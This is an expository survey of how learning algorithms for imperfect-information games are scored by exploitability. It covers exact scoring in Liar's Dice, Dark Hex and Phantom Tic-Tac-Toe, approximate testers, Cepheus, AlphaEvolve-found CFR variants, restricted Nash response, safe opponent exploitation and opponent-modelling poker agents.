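Rudolph and colleagues list 24 earlier papers on learning algorithms for such games. Eighteen report exact exploitability in Leduc poker, and none report it in a game larger than Liar's Dice with one six-sided die per player, which has 24,576 information states. For larger games, researchers relied on matches or approximate scores.

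### Five larger games with exact scores

Rudolph and colleagues therefore wrote a program that computes exact exploitability in five games with between 6 and 27 million information states. One is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. It has 20 possible bids and 15 distinguishable rolls, so by the same rule as for the smaller versions, it has 2²⁰ × 15, or about 15.7 million, information states.

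The other four games are Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Dark Hex, each under two sets of rules. In both, the players can't see each other's moves. Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe is otherwise ordinary tic-tac-toe. In Dark Hex, the players take turns claiming cells on a three-by-three board of hexagons, and the first player tries to connect top to bottom while the second tries to connect left to right. In either game, a player who tries an occupied cell learns that it is taken. Under the classical rules that player then picks another cell, and under the "abrupt" rules the player loses the turn.

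| Game | Positions in the game tree | Information states | Value to first player | Time for exact scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 | 11 seconds |
| Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 | 47 seconds |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 | 47 seconds |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 | 27 seconds |
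| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 | 27 seconds |

A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, so the highest possible exploitability is 1.

Dark Hex is unusual among these games because the first player can always win without randomising. Rudolph and colleagues found a deterministic strategy that does this and confirmed it by playing it against a uniformly random opponent. Such an opponent tries every legal line of play with some probability, so a strategy that never loses to it can't lose to anyone. Every second-player policy loses to best play, so the second player has nothing to learn. An agent's exploitability is therefore the probability that the worst-case opponent beats it when it moves first. The game tests whether a learner can find a safe plan with hidden information, but not whether it can mix its actions properly.

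### How exact scoring became feasible

A game tree with 20 billion positions is too big for an ordinary computer's memory, so the scoring program never stores it. A policy is much smaller, because it needs only one entry for each action at each information state.

1. For each action at each information state, it multiplies together the player's own probabilities for all the actions on the way there, including the action itself. This gives one list of numbers per player, known as the **sequence form** of the policy.
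2. It generates the possible plays of the game as it needs them. It multiplies each final payoff by the chance probabilities and the opponent's number for that play, adds the result to a running total for the responder's last action, and moves on without keeping the play in memory.
3. It runs the usual backward pass over the responder's totals, choosing the best action at each information state.

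The result is the same best response as before, so the score is exact. To save time in the four board games, the program divides the 81 possible pairs of opening moves among several processor threads. In Liar's Dice, the bids are public and only the dice rolled at the start are hidden, so the program can instead go through each sequence of bids once and handle all possible rolls together.

OpenSpiel's general-purpose code took 527 seconds to find a best response in Liar's Dice with two four-sided dice per player, and the new program took 0.45 seconds. With five-sided dice, OpenSpiel ran out of memory on a machine with 256 gigabytes.

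### Seven learning algorithms in the larger games

Rudolph and colleagues used the program to test their hypothesis that ordinary policy-gradient methods, properly tuned, do at least as well as algorithms built on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR. The policy-gradient methods were PPO, its close relative phasic policy gradient (PPG), and magnetic mirror descent. The other algorithms were NFSP, PSRO, R-NaD and ESCHER, a neural-network version of CFR that Stephen McAleer and colleagues published in 2023.

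For each algorithm in each game, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, with three runs of 10 million steps per combination. They then took the five combinations with the lowest average exploitability and ran each ten more times from scratch. The best of 50 noisy scores is partly luck, and fresh runs remove that advantage. The two stages comprised 5,250 and 1,750 runs and used over 345,000 processor hours in total, or about 49 hours per run.

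The ordinary policy-gradient methods performed about as well as each other, and none of the four specialised algorithms outperformed them. NFSP and R-NaD matched or nearly matched them in a few cases. ESCHER was uncompetitive in all five games. PSRO did poorly in most of them, though in Dark Hex several of its settings found an exact equilibrium in only some runs. Matches between the trained agents gave a similar ranking.

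Most of the scores appear only in plots, but a few are given as numbers. PSRO's median exploitability over its 50 settings was at least 0.988 in each of the four board games, and even the best tenth of settings reached only 0.72 to 0.80. PSRO did worse when it trained each new policy for about 20 times as many games, with the best tenth reaching only 0.88 to 0.97. This is probably because the total amount of training was fixed, so training each policy for longer left fewer policies in the pool. For magnetic mirror descent, Rudolph and colleagues report approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in abrupt Dark Hex. An opponent that wins 60% of games and loses 40% has an average payoff of 0.20, so even the stronger methods remained far from equilibrium.

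The runs also support the suspicion that earlier researchers gave policy-gradient methods too small a bonus for randomness. Average scores were best with a bonus weight between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01.

#### Limits of the study

Rudolph and colleagues say their results support the hypothesis but don't establish it. They used five games, four of which resemble one another, and tested only one version each of fictitious play, double oracle and CFR, although dozens of newer variants exist. Different settings or more training might have let the losing algorithms catch up. In preliminary experiments, every algorithm was still improving after 10 million steps.

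The default settings may also have favoured the policy-gradient methods over NFSP. Each setting could vary by roughly a factor of eight in either direction around its default. NFSP's defaults came from an OpenSpiel example written for Leduc poker, while the policy-gradient methods' default randomness bonus came from Sokota and colleagues, who had already tested magnetic mirror descent in two of the five games. Uneven defaults don't explain ESCHER's failure, because most of ESCHER's defaults came from its developers' work on Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and a larger Dark Hex.

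#### Whether the rankings changed with size

The study doesn't directly test whether rankings change as games grow, because Rudolph and colleagues didn't run all seven algorithms in Leduc poker. In 2026, Reddi and colleagues found that NFSP with PPO inside it was less exploitable than PPO alone in Kuhn and Leduc poker, the reverse of how NFSP and PPO ranked in the larger games. But Reddi and colleagues' PPO apparently had no randomness bonus, while Rudolph and colleagues' PPO had a strong one, and that difference alone could explain the reversal. A2C's good score in Leduc poker also suggests that a well-tuned policy-gradient method can do well in small games.

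Results for solvers that store their policies as tables are better evidence, because these solvers use no neural networks or sampling. Rudolph and colleagues ran several of them for 512 iterations. Discounted CFR gives less weight to regrets from earlier iterations.

| Solver | Dark Hex | Abrupt Dark Hex | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | 0.0000002 | 0.1930 | 0.1016 | 0.2872 |
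| CFR | 0.0000004 | 0.0296 | 0.0108 | 0.0162 |
| CFR+ | 0.0000004 | 0.0012 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |
| Discounted CFR | 0.0000004 | 0.0010 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

(The description of the scoring program leaves out the division by two, but the Dark Hex figures only make sense with it. CFR's first player falls 0.0000007 short of a certain win, so NashConv must be at least that large, while the published score is 0.0000004.)

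Lockhart and colleagues found that fictitious play and CFR approached equilibrium at comparable rates in four small games. In three of these larger games, fictitious play is between 6 and 18 times as exploitable as CFR after the same number of iterations. In Dark Hex, where the first player doesn't need to randomise, fictitious play does slightly better than CFR. So the result from small games doesn't hold in general, and the need to randomise seems to matter as well as size.

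### Testing agents when exact scoring is impossible

The five games are still tiny compared with no-limit poker or Go. When a program can't search the whole game, researchers replace the exact best response with an opponent that looks for weaknesses. The opponent may follow a fixed rule, as local best response does in poker, or it may learn.

Finbarr Timbers and colleagues described a general way to train such an opponent in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020). The opponent plays many games against a frozen copy of the agent, as the KataGo adversaries did, and combines a tree search over possible hidden states with neural networks trained on those games. Unlike local best response, the method needs no poker-specific knowledge.

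All these methods give lower bounds. If a tester wins an average of $w_1$ per game as first player and $w_2$ as second player, then

$$\text{exploitability} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2),$$

because a best response does at least as well as the tester in each seat. No such result gives an upper limit. To show that an agent can't lose more than a certain amount, a researcher has to account for every possible opponent, and an approximate search leaves most of them out.

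#### What a tester can miss in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is small enough that a tester's findings can be checked against the exact answer. Suppose the second player bluffs with every jack after a check and otherwise plays the equilibrium strategy. A first player who best-responds wins an average of 1/6 of a chip per hand. At equilibrium the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, so the second player does 2/9 of a chip per hand worse than at equilibrium.

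Local best response chooses each action as if nobody will bet again afterwards. With a queen, it checks and then calls, which is correct. With a king, it compares checking, which it expects to win the two chips in the pot, with betting, which wins those two chips and sometimes a third when a queen calls. It therefore bets, for an average profit of 7/6. The best play is to check and let the opponent bluff into the king, which earns 3/2. With a jack it loses one chip on average, as any first player must here. Overall, local best response wins

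$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(-1 + 0 + \tfrac{7}{6}\right) = \tfrac{1}{18}$$

per hand. This is 1/9 above the game value, so the test reveals exactly half of the weakness.

A learned tester can miss a player's entire shortfall by making one wrong choice at one information state. A best response wins 1/6 per hand from the fixed-action player, mainly by bluffing with the jack. A second player earns only 1/18 per hand at equilibrium, so the fixed-action player's shortfall is 1/9. Suppose a learning opponent tried the jack bluff a few times against kings, lost two chips each time and gave it up. If it still bet its kings and checked its queens, it would break even, and the fixed-action player would appear to do better than the game value.

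More training for the tester may raise the bound, but researchers can't tell from the bound alone how far it is below the agent's true exploitability. Comparing two agents by their bounds is risky for the same reason. If one agent's true exploitability is 0.3 and the tester finds only 0.05, while another's is 0.1 and the tester finds 0.08, the less exploitable agent looks worse. Rudolph and colleagues' games partly address this problem, because researchers can now compare a learned tester with an exact best response in games with millions of information states before using it in a larger game.

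### Cepheus, a large game with an exact score

Exact scoring has worked in one much larger game. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced Cepheus, a program for two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed. After merging states that differ only in the suits' names, limit hold'em has about 1.4 × 10¹³ information states, roughly 500,000 times as many as abrupt Dark Hex.

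CFR+ computed Cepheus's policy by running on the full game for about 68 days, using about 900 core-years of computation. An exact best response to the policy wins 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, averaged over the two seats. Bowling and colleagues had aimed for less than one thousandth because even someone who played 12 hours a day for 70 years could not reliably tell a loss of that size from luck. They therefore called the game essentially solved.

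This was possible because all the bets and shared cards in poker are public, and each player has only two hidden cards. For each public sequence of bets and shared cards, a program can handle all the possible hands at once, much as Rudolph and colleagues' program does with the dice in Liar's Dice. This shortcut doesn't apply to Dark Hex, where the moves are hidden. Whether an exact score is feasible therefore depends on what a game hides as well as its size.

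Cepheus is also an example of how a small-game result can carry over to a much larger game. CFR's guarantee doesn't depend on a game being small, and Cepheus stored a separate entry for every information state, so it didn't have to generalize to situations missing from its training. Its success therefore isn't evidence against Rudolph and colleagues' objection, which concerns neural networks that do have to generalize.

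### Searching for new algorithms with small-game scores

Researchers who choose algorithms by their scores in small games may end up with algorithms that suit only those games. This risk grows when a computer chooses among far more algorithms than a person would try.

Li and colleagues ran such a search with a language model in a 2026 project, using Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system. They began with CFR+ and divided its code into three parts. The first adds up regrets, the second turns them into the next policy, and the third computes the average policy. They instructed the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to reduce exploitability and let it rewrite any of the three parts.

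Each candidate's overall score was its average exploitability after 1,000 iterations in four games: three-player Kuhn poker, two-player Leduc poker, Goofspiel with four cards, and Liar's Dice with one five-sided die each. Fourteen other games were held out of the search. Eleven of them, such as four-player Kuhn poker and Goofspiel with five cards, belong to the same families as the search games. The other three are Colonel Blotto, in which players divide troops among battlefields, and two sizes of Battleship. The largest of these games has 347,810 information states.

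The search produced an algorithm called VAD-CFR. Compared with seven human-designed versions of CFR, it ranked in the top three in all 18 games and had the lowest exploitability in 15. At least 11 of those 15 must be held-out games, which means much of the improvement transferred.

#### Which parts of the algorithm transferred

Li and colleagues then removed parts of VAD-CFR one at a time. The table shows their logarithmic scores as ratios, where 1 means the same exploitability as the full algorithm and higher is worse. To limit the effect of outliers, they averaged the scores from the middle half of the games in each group.

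| Version | Search games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Without adjusting to how much regrets fluctuate | 7.0 | 1.07 |
| Without extra weight on new positive regrets | 9.0 | 1.6 |
| Without predicting the next regrets | 10.7 million | 8.0 |
| Without forgetting negative regrets faster | 15,600 | 11.6 |
| Without a 500-iteration delay before averaging | 180,000 | 101 |
| Simplified version (WOP-CFR) | 6.3 | 0.76 |

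The adjustment for fluctuating regrets made a sevenfold difference in the games used for the search and almost none elsewhere, which is the usual sign of overfitting. The simplified version keeps only the prediction, the faster forgetting and the delay. It is about six times as exploitable as VAD-CFR in the search games but 24% less exploitable in the held-out ones.

The largest ratio also illustrates Rudolph and colleagues' point about precision. Removing a component can make exploitability ten million times higher only if the full algorithm's exploitability was below a millionth of a chip or point in at least one game. A solver that stores exact tables can make use of such precision, but a neural network in a game with millions of information states falls far short of it.

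Parts of VAD-CFR might also fail to transfer because its code uses constants fixed in the game's own payoff units. It assumes that regrets will rarely exceed 2 and stops any total from falling below −20. Multiplying every payoff by 100 would therefore change how the algorithm behaves, even though the game would be strategically the same. The simplified version has no such constants, and rescaling the payoffs leaves its policies unchanged.

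The tests on held-out games can't show whether the algorithm is overfitted to the number of iterations, because they ran for 1,000 iterations, the same number used to score algorithms during the search. The algorithm found by the search ignores the first 500 iterations when it computes the average policy, so a run stopped after 400 would have no average policy.

The 24% improvement isn't a clean test result either, because the researchers saw the held-out scores before deciding which components to keep. The three unrelated games also have little influence on the average, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the fourteen games' scores. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their result mainly concerns games from the same families. They report only one run of the search and didn't compare the new algorithms with neural-network methods such as Deep CFR.

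A parallel search for better ways to mix PSRO's pool of policies had a similar but milder result. The simplified version was about 9% more exploitable than the original discovered method in the games used for the search, but 13% less exploitable in the held-out games.

#### Searching by match results instead

In their other 2026 project, Li and colleagues developed tree-search programs by having them play matches in 50 games, and checked exploitability only afterward. The better match results carried over to most new games, with the new search procedures ranking above a standard AlphaZero-style search in 62% of 19 held-out games and 70% of 360 computer-generated ones. Exploitability also fell, and in Leduc poker the new procedure did better with 100 simulations per decision than the standard one did with 1,000.

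Even so, the best combination of evolved components had an exploitability of 0.907 in Leduc poker, which is 38% of random play's and more than nine times CFR's after 100 iterations. A match-based search can improve play in hundreds of games and still leave an agent very exploitable in a game with 936 information states.

### What small games are still good for

Small games help expose programming errors because researchers know what the answer should be. When Rudolph and colleagues moved NFSP's code from one neural-network library to another, they first compared the old and new versions' exploitability in Leduc poker. If the two had differed, they could have looked for the mistake before using thousands of processor hours on games where nobody knew what NFSP should score. The plateau in Rawat's fictitious-play results is a bug that a known theorem and a 12-state game are enough to reveal.

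A small game can also provide a counterexample to a general claim. In matching pennies, for example, policy-gradient self-play spirals outwards, so it doesn't always converge in two-player zero-sum games. In 2009, Kevin Waugh and colleagues used Leduc poker to test an assumption behind the poker programs of the time. Developers solved simplified versions of poker that treated similar hands as the same, and they expected finer distinctions between hands to make the resulting policy less exploitable. Leduc poker is small enough to check this exactly, and finer distinctions sometimes made the policy more exploitable. The result doesn't show how often this happens in Texas hold'em, but it does show that developers can't assume finer distinctions will help.

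Exact scores also help researchers find the cause of a problem. In the PSRO experiments, Li and colleagues computed best responses and payoffs exactly instead of learning or sampling them, so any difference between two versions had to come from how each mixed its pool. A researcher comparing the same versions in a large game couldn't easily tell a bad mixture from a badly trained best response.

Their tree-search project contains a clearer case. With the other components unchanged, adding an evolved method for guessing the opponent's hidden cards raised exploitability from 0.907 to 1.207 in Leduc poker and from 0.475 to 0.570 in Liar's Dice. The method infers likely cards from the opponent's actions, and Li and colleagues attribute the rise to a worst-case opponent's ability to choose actions that mislead it. The same inferences might well have helped against ordinary opponents, so match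 results could easily have hidden the problem.

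## Can an agent profit from weak opponents without becoming exploitable?

An agent can profit from a weak opponent without risk only if the opponent's mistakes reduce its payoff against at least one equilibrium policy. Many mistakes reduce the opponent's payoff only when the agent leaves equilibrium to take advantage of them, and then a different opponent can exploit the agent.

### The price of extra profit in Kuhn poker

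Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker follows the equilibrium except that it never bluffs, so after a check it bets only with a king. Every equilibrium policy for the first player still loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, because against equilibrium play the second player does equally well whether it bluffs or checks with a jack.

The first player can profit by folding every queen to a bet. The fixed-action player does this and averages 0. If the first player also opens with a bet on every king, it averages +1/18, which is the maximum.

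| First player's policy | Average against the non-bluffer | Average against its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium | −1/18 | −1/18 |
| Fixed-action player | 0 | −1/6 |
| Best response to the non-bluffer | +1/18 | −5/18 |

The best response in the table also opens with a bet on a third of its jacks. These bets make no difference against the non-bluffer, but without them its worst case would be −1/3.

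Because the three policies lie on a straight line, a first-player policy that averages $g$ against the non-bluffer has a worst-case average of at most $-1/6 - 2g$. Each extra chip won from the non-bluffer therefore adds at least two chips to the possible loss against an opponent who bluffs with every jack.

### Restricted Nash response

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much the agent trusts its model of the opponent. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, turned this trust into a number $p$. They imagine a game that starts with a hidden, weighted coin flip. With probability $p$ the opponent must follow the model $m$ for the whole hand, and otherwise it may play however it likes. A **restricted Nash response** is the agent's equilibrium policy in this modified game. For a first player, it solves

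$$\max_x \Big[\, p\, u(x, m) + (1-p) \min_y u(x, y) \,\Big].$$

At $p = 0$ this gives an ordinary equilibrium policy, and at $p = 1$ it gives a best response to the model.

For any $p$ above zero, a restricted Nash response earns at least as much against the model as any policy that is no more exploitable. If another policy earned more against the model and had an equal or better worst case, its total in the formula would be higher, so the restricted Nash response couldn't have been the solution. In 2004, Peter McCracken and Michael Bowling proposed looking directly for the best policy within a fixed limit on worst-case losses. Johanson and colleagues considered that infeasible even for games of moderate size, and their method needs only an equilibrium of a slightly altered game, which CFR can find.

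In Kuhn poker with the non-bluffing model, the first player's response stays at equilibrium while $p$ is below 2/3, because the opponent can make up for the hands in which it must not bluff by bluffing more in the others. At $p = 1/2$, for example, it bluffs with two thirds of its jacks when it is free to choose, which restores the equilibrium rate of 1/3 overall. Above 2/3, the opponent cannot reach that rate even by bluffing with every jack when it is free to choose, so the first player's response switches to the policy in the bottom row of the table. At exactly 2/3, every policy on the line is equally good, including the fixed-action player.

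In any finite game, the curve of gain against risk consists of straight segments, and here there is only one. The curves that Johanson and colleagues plotted for Texas hold'em bend sharply, so an agent can remove most of the risk by accepting slightly less profit against the model.

#### Tests in Texas hold'em

The researchers modelled seven programs for two-player limit hold'em, typically from five million observed hands each. For each model, they computed a plain best response and a restricted one, with $p$ chosen to keep the restricted response's shortfall from the game value near 100 thousandths of a small bet (equal to the big blind) per hand. They could compute that shortfall only in a simplified version of hold'em, so the risk in the full game may be larger. The table shows results for three of the seven targets. The "field" is all seven programs plus a near-equilibrium player.

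| Target program | Near-equilibrium player's win against it | Best response's win against it | Restricted response's win against it | Best response's average against the field | Restricted response's average against the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 | −129 | 43 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 | −148 | 46 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 | −142 | 78 |

The best responses won the most from their targets but lost heavily to almost every other opponent. The best response to PsOpti4 even lost to A60, a failed experimental program that the near-equilibrium player beat easily. The restricted responses kept a good part of the profit and never lost more than 45 thousandths per hand to any opponent.

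But the near-equilibrium player averaged 56 against the same field without modelling any opponent, and three of the seven restricted responses averaged less than that. A single restricted response therefore isn't always better than equilibrium play when the agent doesn't know whom it will meet. Johanson and colleagues got better results by combining four restricted responses in a program that chose among them by how well each was doing in the match. In 1,000-hand matches, this program won more than the near-equilibrium player against two competition programs that the researchers had not modelled. A similar combination of plain best responses did poorly against both.

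### How an opponent can feign a weakness

An agent that learns about its opponent during a match faces an extra risk, because the opponent controls what the agent learns. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors agent plays uniformly at random until it sees ten rocks in a row, then plays paper for ten rounds and starts counting again. An opponent can play rock ten times, breaking even on average against random play, and then play scissors ten times and win every round. By repeating this cycle, the opponent gains an average of half a point per round.

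To detect this, the researcher has to treat the entire match as one large game, in which the agent's information state includes all the earlier rounds, and find the best response to the agent's strategy in that game. The best-responding opponent can then accept a loss early on to set up a larger gain later. Scoring only the agent's starting policy would miss the problem, since uniform play has an exploitability of zero. Scoring the agent round by round in matches against random players would also miss it, because they almost never play ten rocks in a row.

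That calculation quickly becomes impossible. A single hand of Kuhn poker has 30 possible complete plays, so 100 hands have 30¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁸.

The same trick works in Kuhn poker. Suppose an agent always plays first, and keeps to equilibrium for 100 hands while it studies the opponent. It sees no bluffs, so it switches to the fixed-action policy for another 100 hands. An opponent who was only pretending not to bluff now bluffs with every jack. The agent loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand in the first half and 1/6 in the second, for a total of about 22 chips, compared with 11 if it had stayed at equilibrium. The opponent lost nothing by pretending, because a first player at equilibrium doesn't profit when the opponent fails to bluff.

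### Safe exploitation

**Safe exploitation** means profiting from an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing at least the game value in expectation. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm proved that it is possible, after conjecturing in 2011 that it was not. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) gives algorithms that risk only what the opponent's mistakes have already given away in expectation. An agent that uses one of them for $T$ hands in a seat whose value is $v$ has an expected total of at least $Tv$ against any opponent, including one who feigns a weakness.

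The agent keeps a balance $k$, which starts at zero. On each hand it may use only a policy whose shortfall from the game value is no more than $k$. Afterwards it updates the balance:

$$k_{t+1} = k_t + u(x_t, \tau_t) - v .$$

Here $x_t$ is the policy the agent used, and $\tau_t$ is the most damaging opponent policy consistent with what the opponent just did. The agent therefore assumes that the opponent would have played perfectly in every situation that didn't come up, which can only understate the opponent's mistakes. The agent never stakes more than the balance, so the balance never falls below zero, and the expected total therefore can't fall below $Tv$.

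For example, suppose the agent plays first in Kuhn poker with the $a = 1/3$ equilibrium, bets a king, and the opponent calls with a jack. An opponent who makes that call but otherwise plays perfectly loses 1/9 of a chip per hand to this policy. The game value is −1/18, so the balance rises by 1/9 + 1/18 = 1/6. The fixed-action policy has a shortfall of 1/9, so the balance is now large enough for the agent to use it for one hand. If the opponent makes no visible mistake on that hand, the balance drops to 1/18. If the opponent instead holds a jack and checks when it should have bluffed, the balance grows by 1/18, because the fixed-action policy averages 0 against an opponent who never bluffs.

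The agent must decide how much to risk from its expected gains rather than the chips it has actually won. Against an equilibrium opponent, it would sometimes be ahead through luck alone. If it then risked those winnings, the opponent could punish it, leaving nothing to offset its losses in the matches where it was behind.

#### When safe profit is possible

The balance can rise above zero only if the opponent makes a mistake that lowers its expected payoff against an equilibrium policy. Ganzfried and Sandholm call such a mistake a gift. Formally, safe profit is possible when the opponent's policy fails to be a best response to at least one equilibrium policy.

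Calling an opening bet with a jack in Kuhn poker is a gift, but the agent gains from it only if its equilibrium policy sometimes opens with a bet. An opponent who never bluffs gives no gift by doing so, because every first-player equilibrium policy earns exactly −1/18 against that choice. A safe agent therefore can't start to exploit a non-bluffer who makes no other mistakes, however many hands it watches. Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every policy breaks even against equilibrium play, so an agent can't profit without some risk even from a player who always picks rock.

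#### Experiments in enlarged Kuhn poker

*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) adapts three of Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms and tests them in two enlarged versions of Kuhn poker, one with six cards and one with four bet sizes. All three algorithms keep a balance but use it differently. "Risk what you've won" always plays the policy that earns the most against its model of the opponent within the current balance. "Exploit when possible" keeps its starting policy until the balance covers a full best response. "Exploit at the end" saves its balance for the last part of the match.

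The table gives average chips per hand for the game with four bet sizes. The agent always played first and started from a policy very close to equilibrium. Each figure comes from 40,000 matches of 1,000 hands, with an error margin below 0.001. The "deceptive" opponent played at random for 100 hands and then switched to a best response for the other 900.

| Agent | Random opponent | Deceptive opponent | Slightly flawed opponent | Near-equilibrium opponent |
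|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium policy, no adaptation | 0.239 | −0.018 | −0.027 | −0.056 |
| Exploit at the end | 0.321 | −0.029 | −0.027 | −0.056 |
| Exploit when possible | 0.445 | −0.007 | −0.018 | −0.055 |
| Risk what you've won | 0.583 | 0.002 | −0.010 | −0.056 |

The game value is about −0.056, and every agent earned at least that, within the margin of error, against all four opponents. Risking the balance as it grew more than doubled the profit from random play. It also increased profit against the deceptive opponent, which lost money by playing randomly for 100 hands and then stopped making mistakes. Saving the balance for the end earned less against that opponent than not adapting at all, because the mistakes had ended by then.

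A deceptive opponent that feigned only mistakes that lose it nothing would be a different test. The guarantee would still hold, but the agent would have no balance to use for profiting from the opponent.

#### Starting from an approximate equilibrium

Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms need at least one exact equilibrium policy, which nobody has for a game like no-limit hold'em. Jeary and Turrini replace the game value $v$ in the update with the worst-case payoff of whatever policy the agent starts from. This guarantees that the agent does no worse over the match than its starting policy would in the worst case.

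To test this, they solved a version of the four-bet game with just one bet size and used the result as the starting policy in the full game. "Risk what you've won" raised this policy's average against the random opponent from 0.432 to 0.662 and reduced its loss to the deceptive opponent from 0.223 to 0.155. However, it guaranteed only −0.297 per hand, which is the starting policy's worst case and far below the game value.

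A bad starting policy can even increase profits. In the six-card game, "risk what you've won" earned 0.481 per hand from the random opponent when it started from a crude three-card solution, but 0.270 when it started from a near-equilibrium one. This is probably because a lower guarantee lets the agent risk more from the first hand.

*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also argues that the traditional standard of safety is too strict for large games, where even agents that don't try to exploit anyone are exploitable. Both groups ask how much risk adaptation adds, which is a more practical question when the agent was never at equilibrium. The algorithms Jeary and Turrini tested assume that the agent sees the opponent's card after every hand. In real poker, players don't show the hands they fold, so an agent would have less evidence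 of its opponent's mistakes.

### Forty-three programs for repeated rock-paper-scissors

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) scores agents on profit and exploitability together. A match lasts 1,000 rounds, and the opponents are 43 programs from two competitions that Darse Billings ran around 2000. Some are deliberately weak, such as one that always plays rock and one that follows the digits of pi. Others try to predict their opponent.

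Each agent gets two scores. The first is its average total against a randomly chosen program from the pool. The second, "within-population exploitability", is the average total that the pool's most successful program wins from it. Subtracting the second from the first gives the overall score. (Since both seats are identical, the second score uses the same scale as half of NashConv, summed over 1,000 rounds, but it considers only 43 possible opponents.)

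| Player | Average total | Loss to the worst program in the pool | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 | 285 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255 | 5 | 250 |
| PopRL | 258 | 11 | 247 |
| Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters | 201 | 46 | 155 |
| Regret minimiser with expert rules | 165 | 16 | 149 |
| IMPALA, trained against a copy of itself | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Uniform random | 0 | 9 | −9 |
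| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 | −1,610 |

Greenberg and Iocaine Powder won the original competitions. Iocaine Powder predicts the opponent's next move in several ways, including from the frequency of past moves and from repeated patterns, and accounts for the possibility that the opponent may be predicting its moves too. It then follows whichever strategy would have scored best so far. Greenberg extends this approach with more predictors.

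Standard reinforcement-learning agents that trained against copies of themselves learned, at best, to play almost randomly. This made them hard to exploit but earned them little. The regret minimiser learned during the match, by weighing simple rules such as "beat the opponent's last move".

PopRL, the researchers' own method, came closest to the two champions. It trains IMPALA, a policy-gradient learner with memory, against the 43 programs and another PopRL agent. The design borrows from restricted Nash response, with the second agent as the opponent that is free to look for weaknesses. PopRL had the advantage of training against the same programs it was tested against. IMPALA averaged about 220 when it trained and played against all 43 programs, but only 120 to 130 when it trained against 33 and played the other ten.

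PopRL scored slightly worse than Iocaine Powder, but the difference may not be meaningful. Uniform random play can't be exploited, yet its exploitability score is 9 because the measure uses whichever program happened to do best against it in a limited number of matches. If the researchers measured PopRL the same way, noise could account for much of its exploitability score of 11 and for its ranking below Iocaine Powder, but not for the 37-point gap between PopRL and Greenberg.

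#### What a fixed pool of opponents can miss

Exploitability within the pool is only a lower bound on true exploitability. Lanctot and colleagues checked the size of the gap by training eight learners to exploit each program separately. The pool's best exploiter won an average of 316 points per match, and the best trained exploiter won 420, which is also a lower bound.

The researchers gave Chinchilla the history of the match, took the opponent move it rated most likely, and always played the move that beats that one. The resulting agent never randomises, so an opponent with a copy of the same model and instructions could predict every move and win all 1,000 rounds. Its true exploitability is therefore 1,000 points per match, compared with the 46 recorded in the pool, where none of the 43 programs had a copy of Chinchilla.

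### AlphaExploitem in Kuhn and Leduc poker

In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a neural network to recognise and exploit weak poker players using the hands it has already played against them. They built on AlphaHoldem, a 2022 program that learns poker through self-play but treats every hand separately. AlphaExploitem adds a transformer that condenses each earlier hand into a short list of numbers and looks for patterns across those summaries. The rest of the network handles the current hand.

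The agent learns with PPO against three groups of opponents:

- a league of its strongest past versions, which pushes it towards sound play;
- hand-written flawed players, seven in Kuhn poker and eight in Leduc, such as one that folds everything and one that raises almost every time;
- a wider collection of its past versions, which have their own memory of earlier hands and so can adapt to it.

The researchers tested the agent on the flawed players from training and on others it had never played against. To measure how much its memory contributed, they also tested the same trained network with the earlier hands hidden. The figures are average winnings in chips per hand over both seats. The last row is the average of what a best response to each opponent would win.

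| Player | Kuhn, training opponents | Kuhn, new opponents | Leduc, training opponents | Leduc, new opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium policy | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| AlphaExploitem, earlier hands hidden | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| AlphaExploitem | 0.38 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Best response to each opponent | 0.41 | 0.24 | 1.53 | 1.92 |

(One of the new Kuhn opponents switches between two styles every 50 hands. Murgoci and colleagues compute its best response as if it played a fixed average of the two. Treating the styles separately raises the last row's figure from 0.20 to 0.24.)

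AlphaExploitem earned more than twice as much as equilibrium play in all four tests. Memory accounts for about half of its profit in Leduc poker and most of it in Kuhn, where a single hand reveals little about an opponent. Its performance held up well against new opponents in Leduc, but in Kuhn its share of the possible profit fell from over 90% to about 40%. Many of the new opponents play variations of the styles used in training, so the tests don't show how well it would exploit an entirely unfamiliar kind of mistake.

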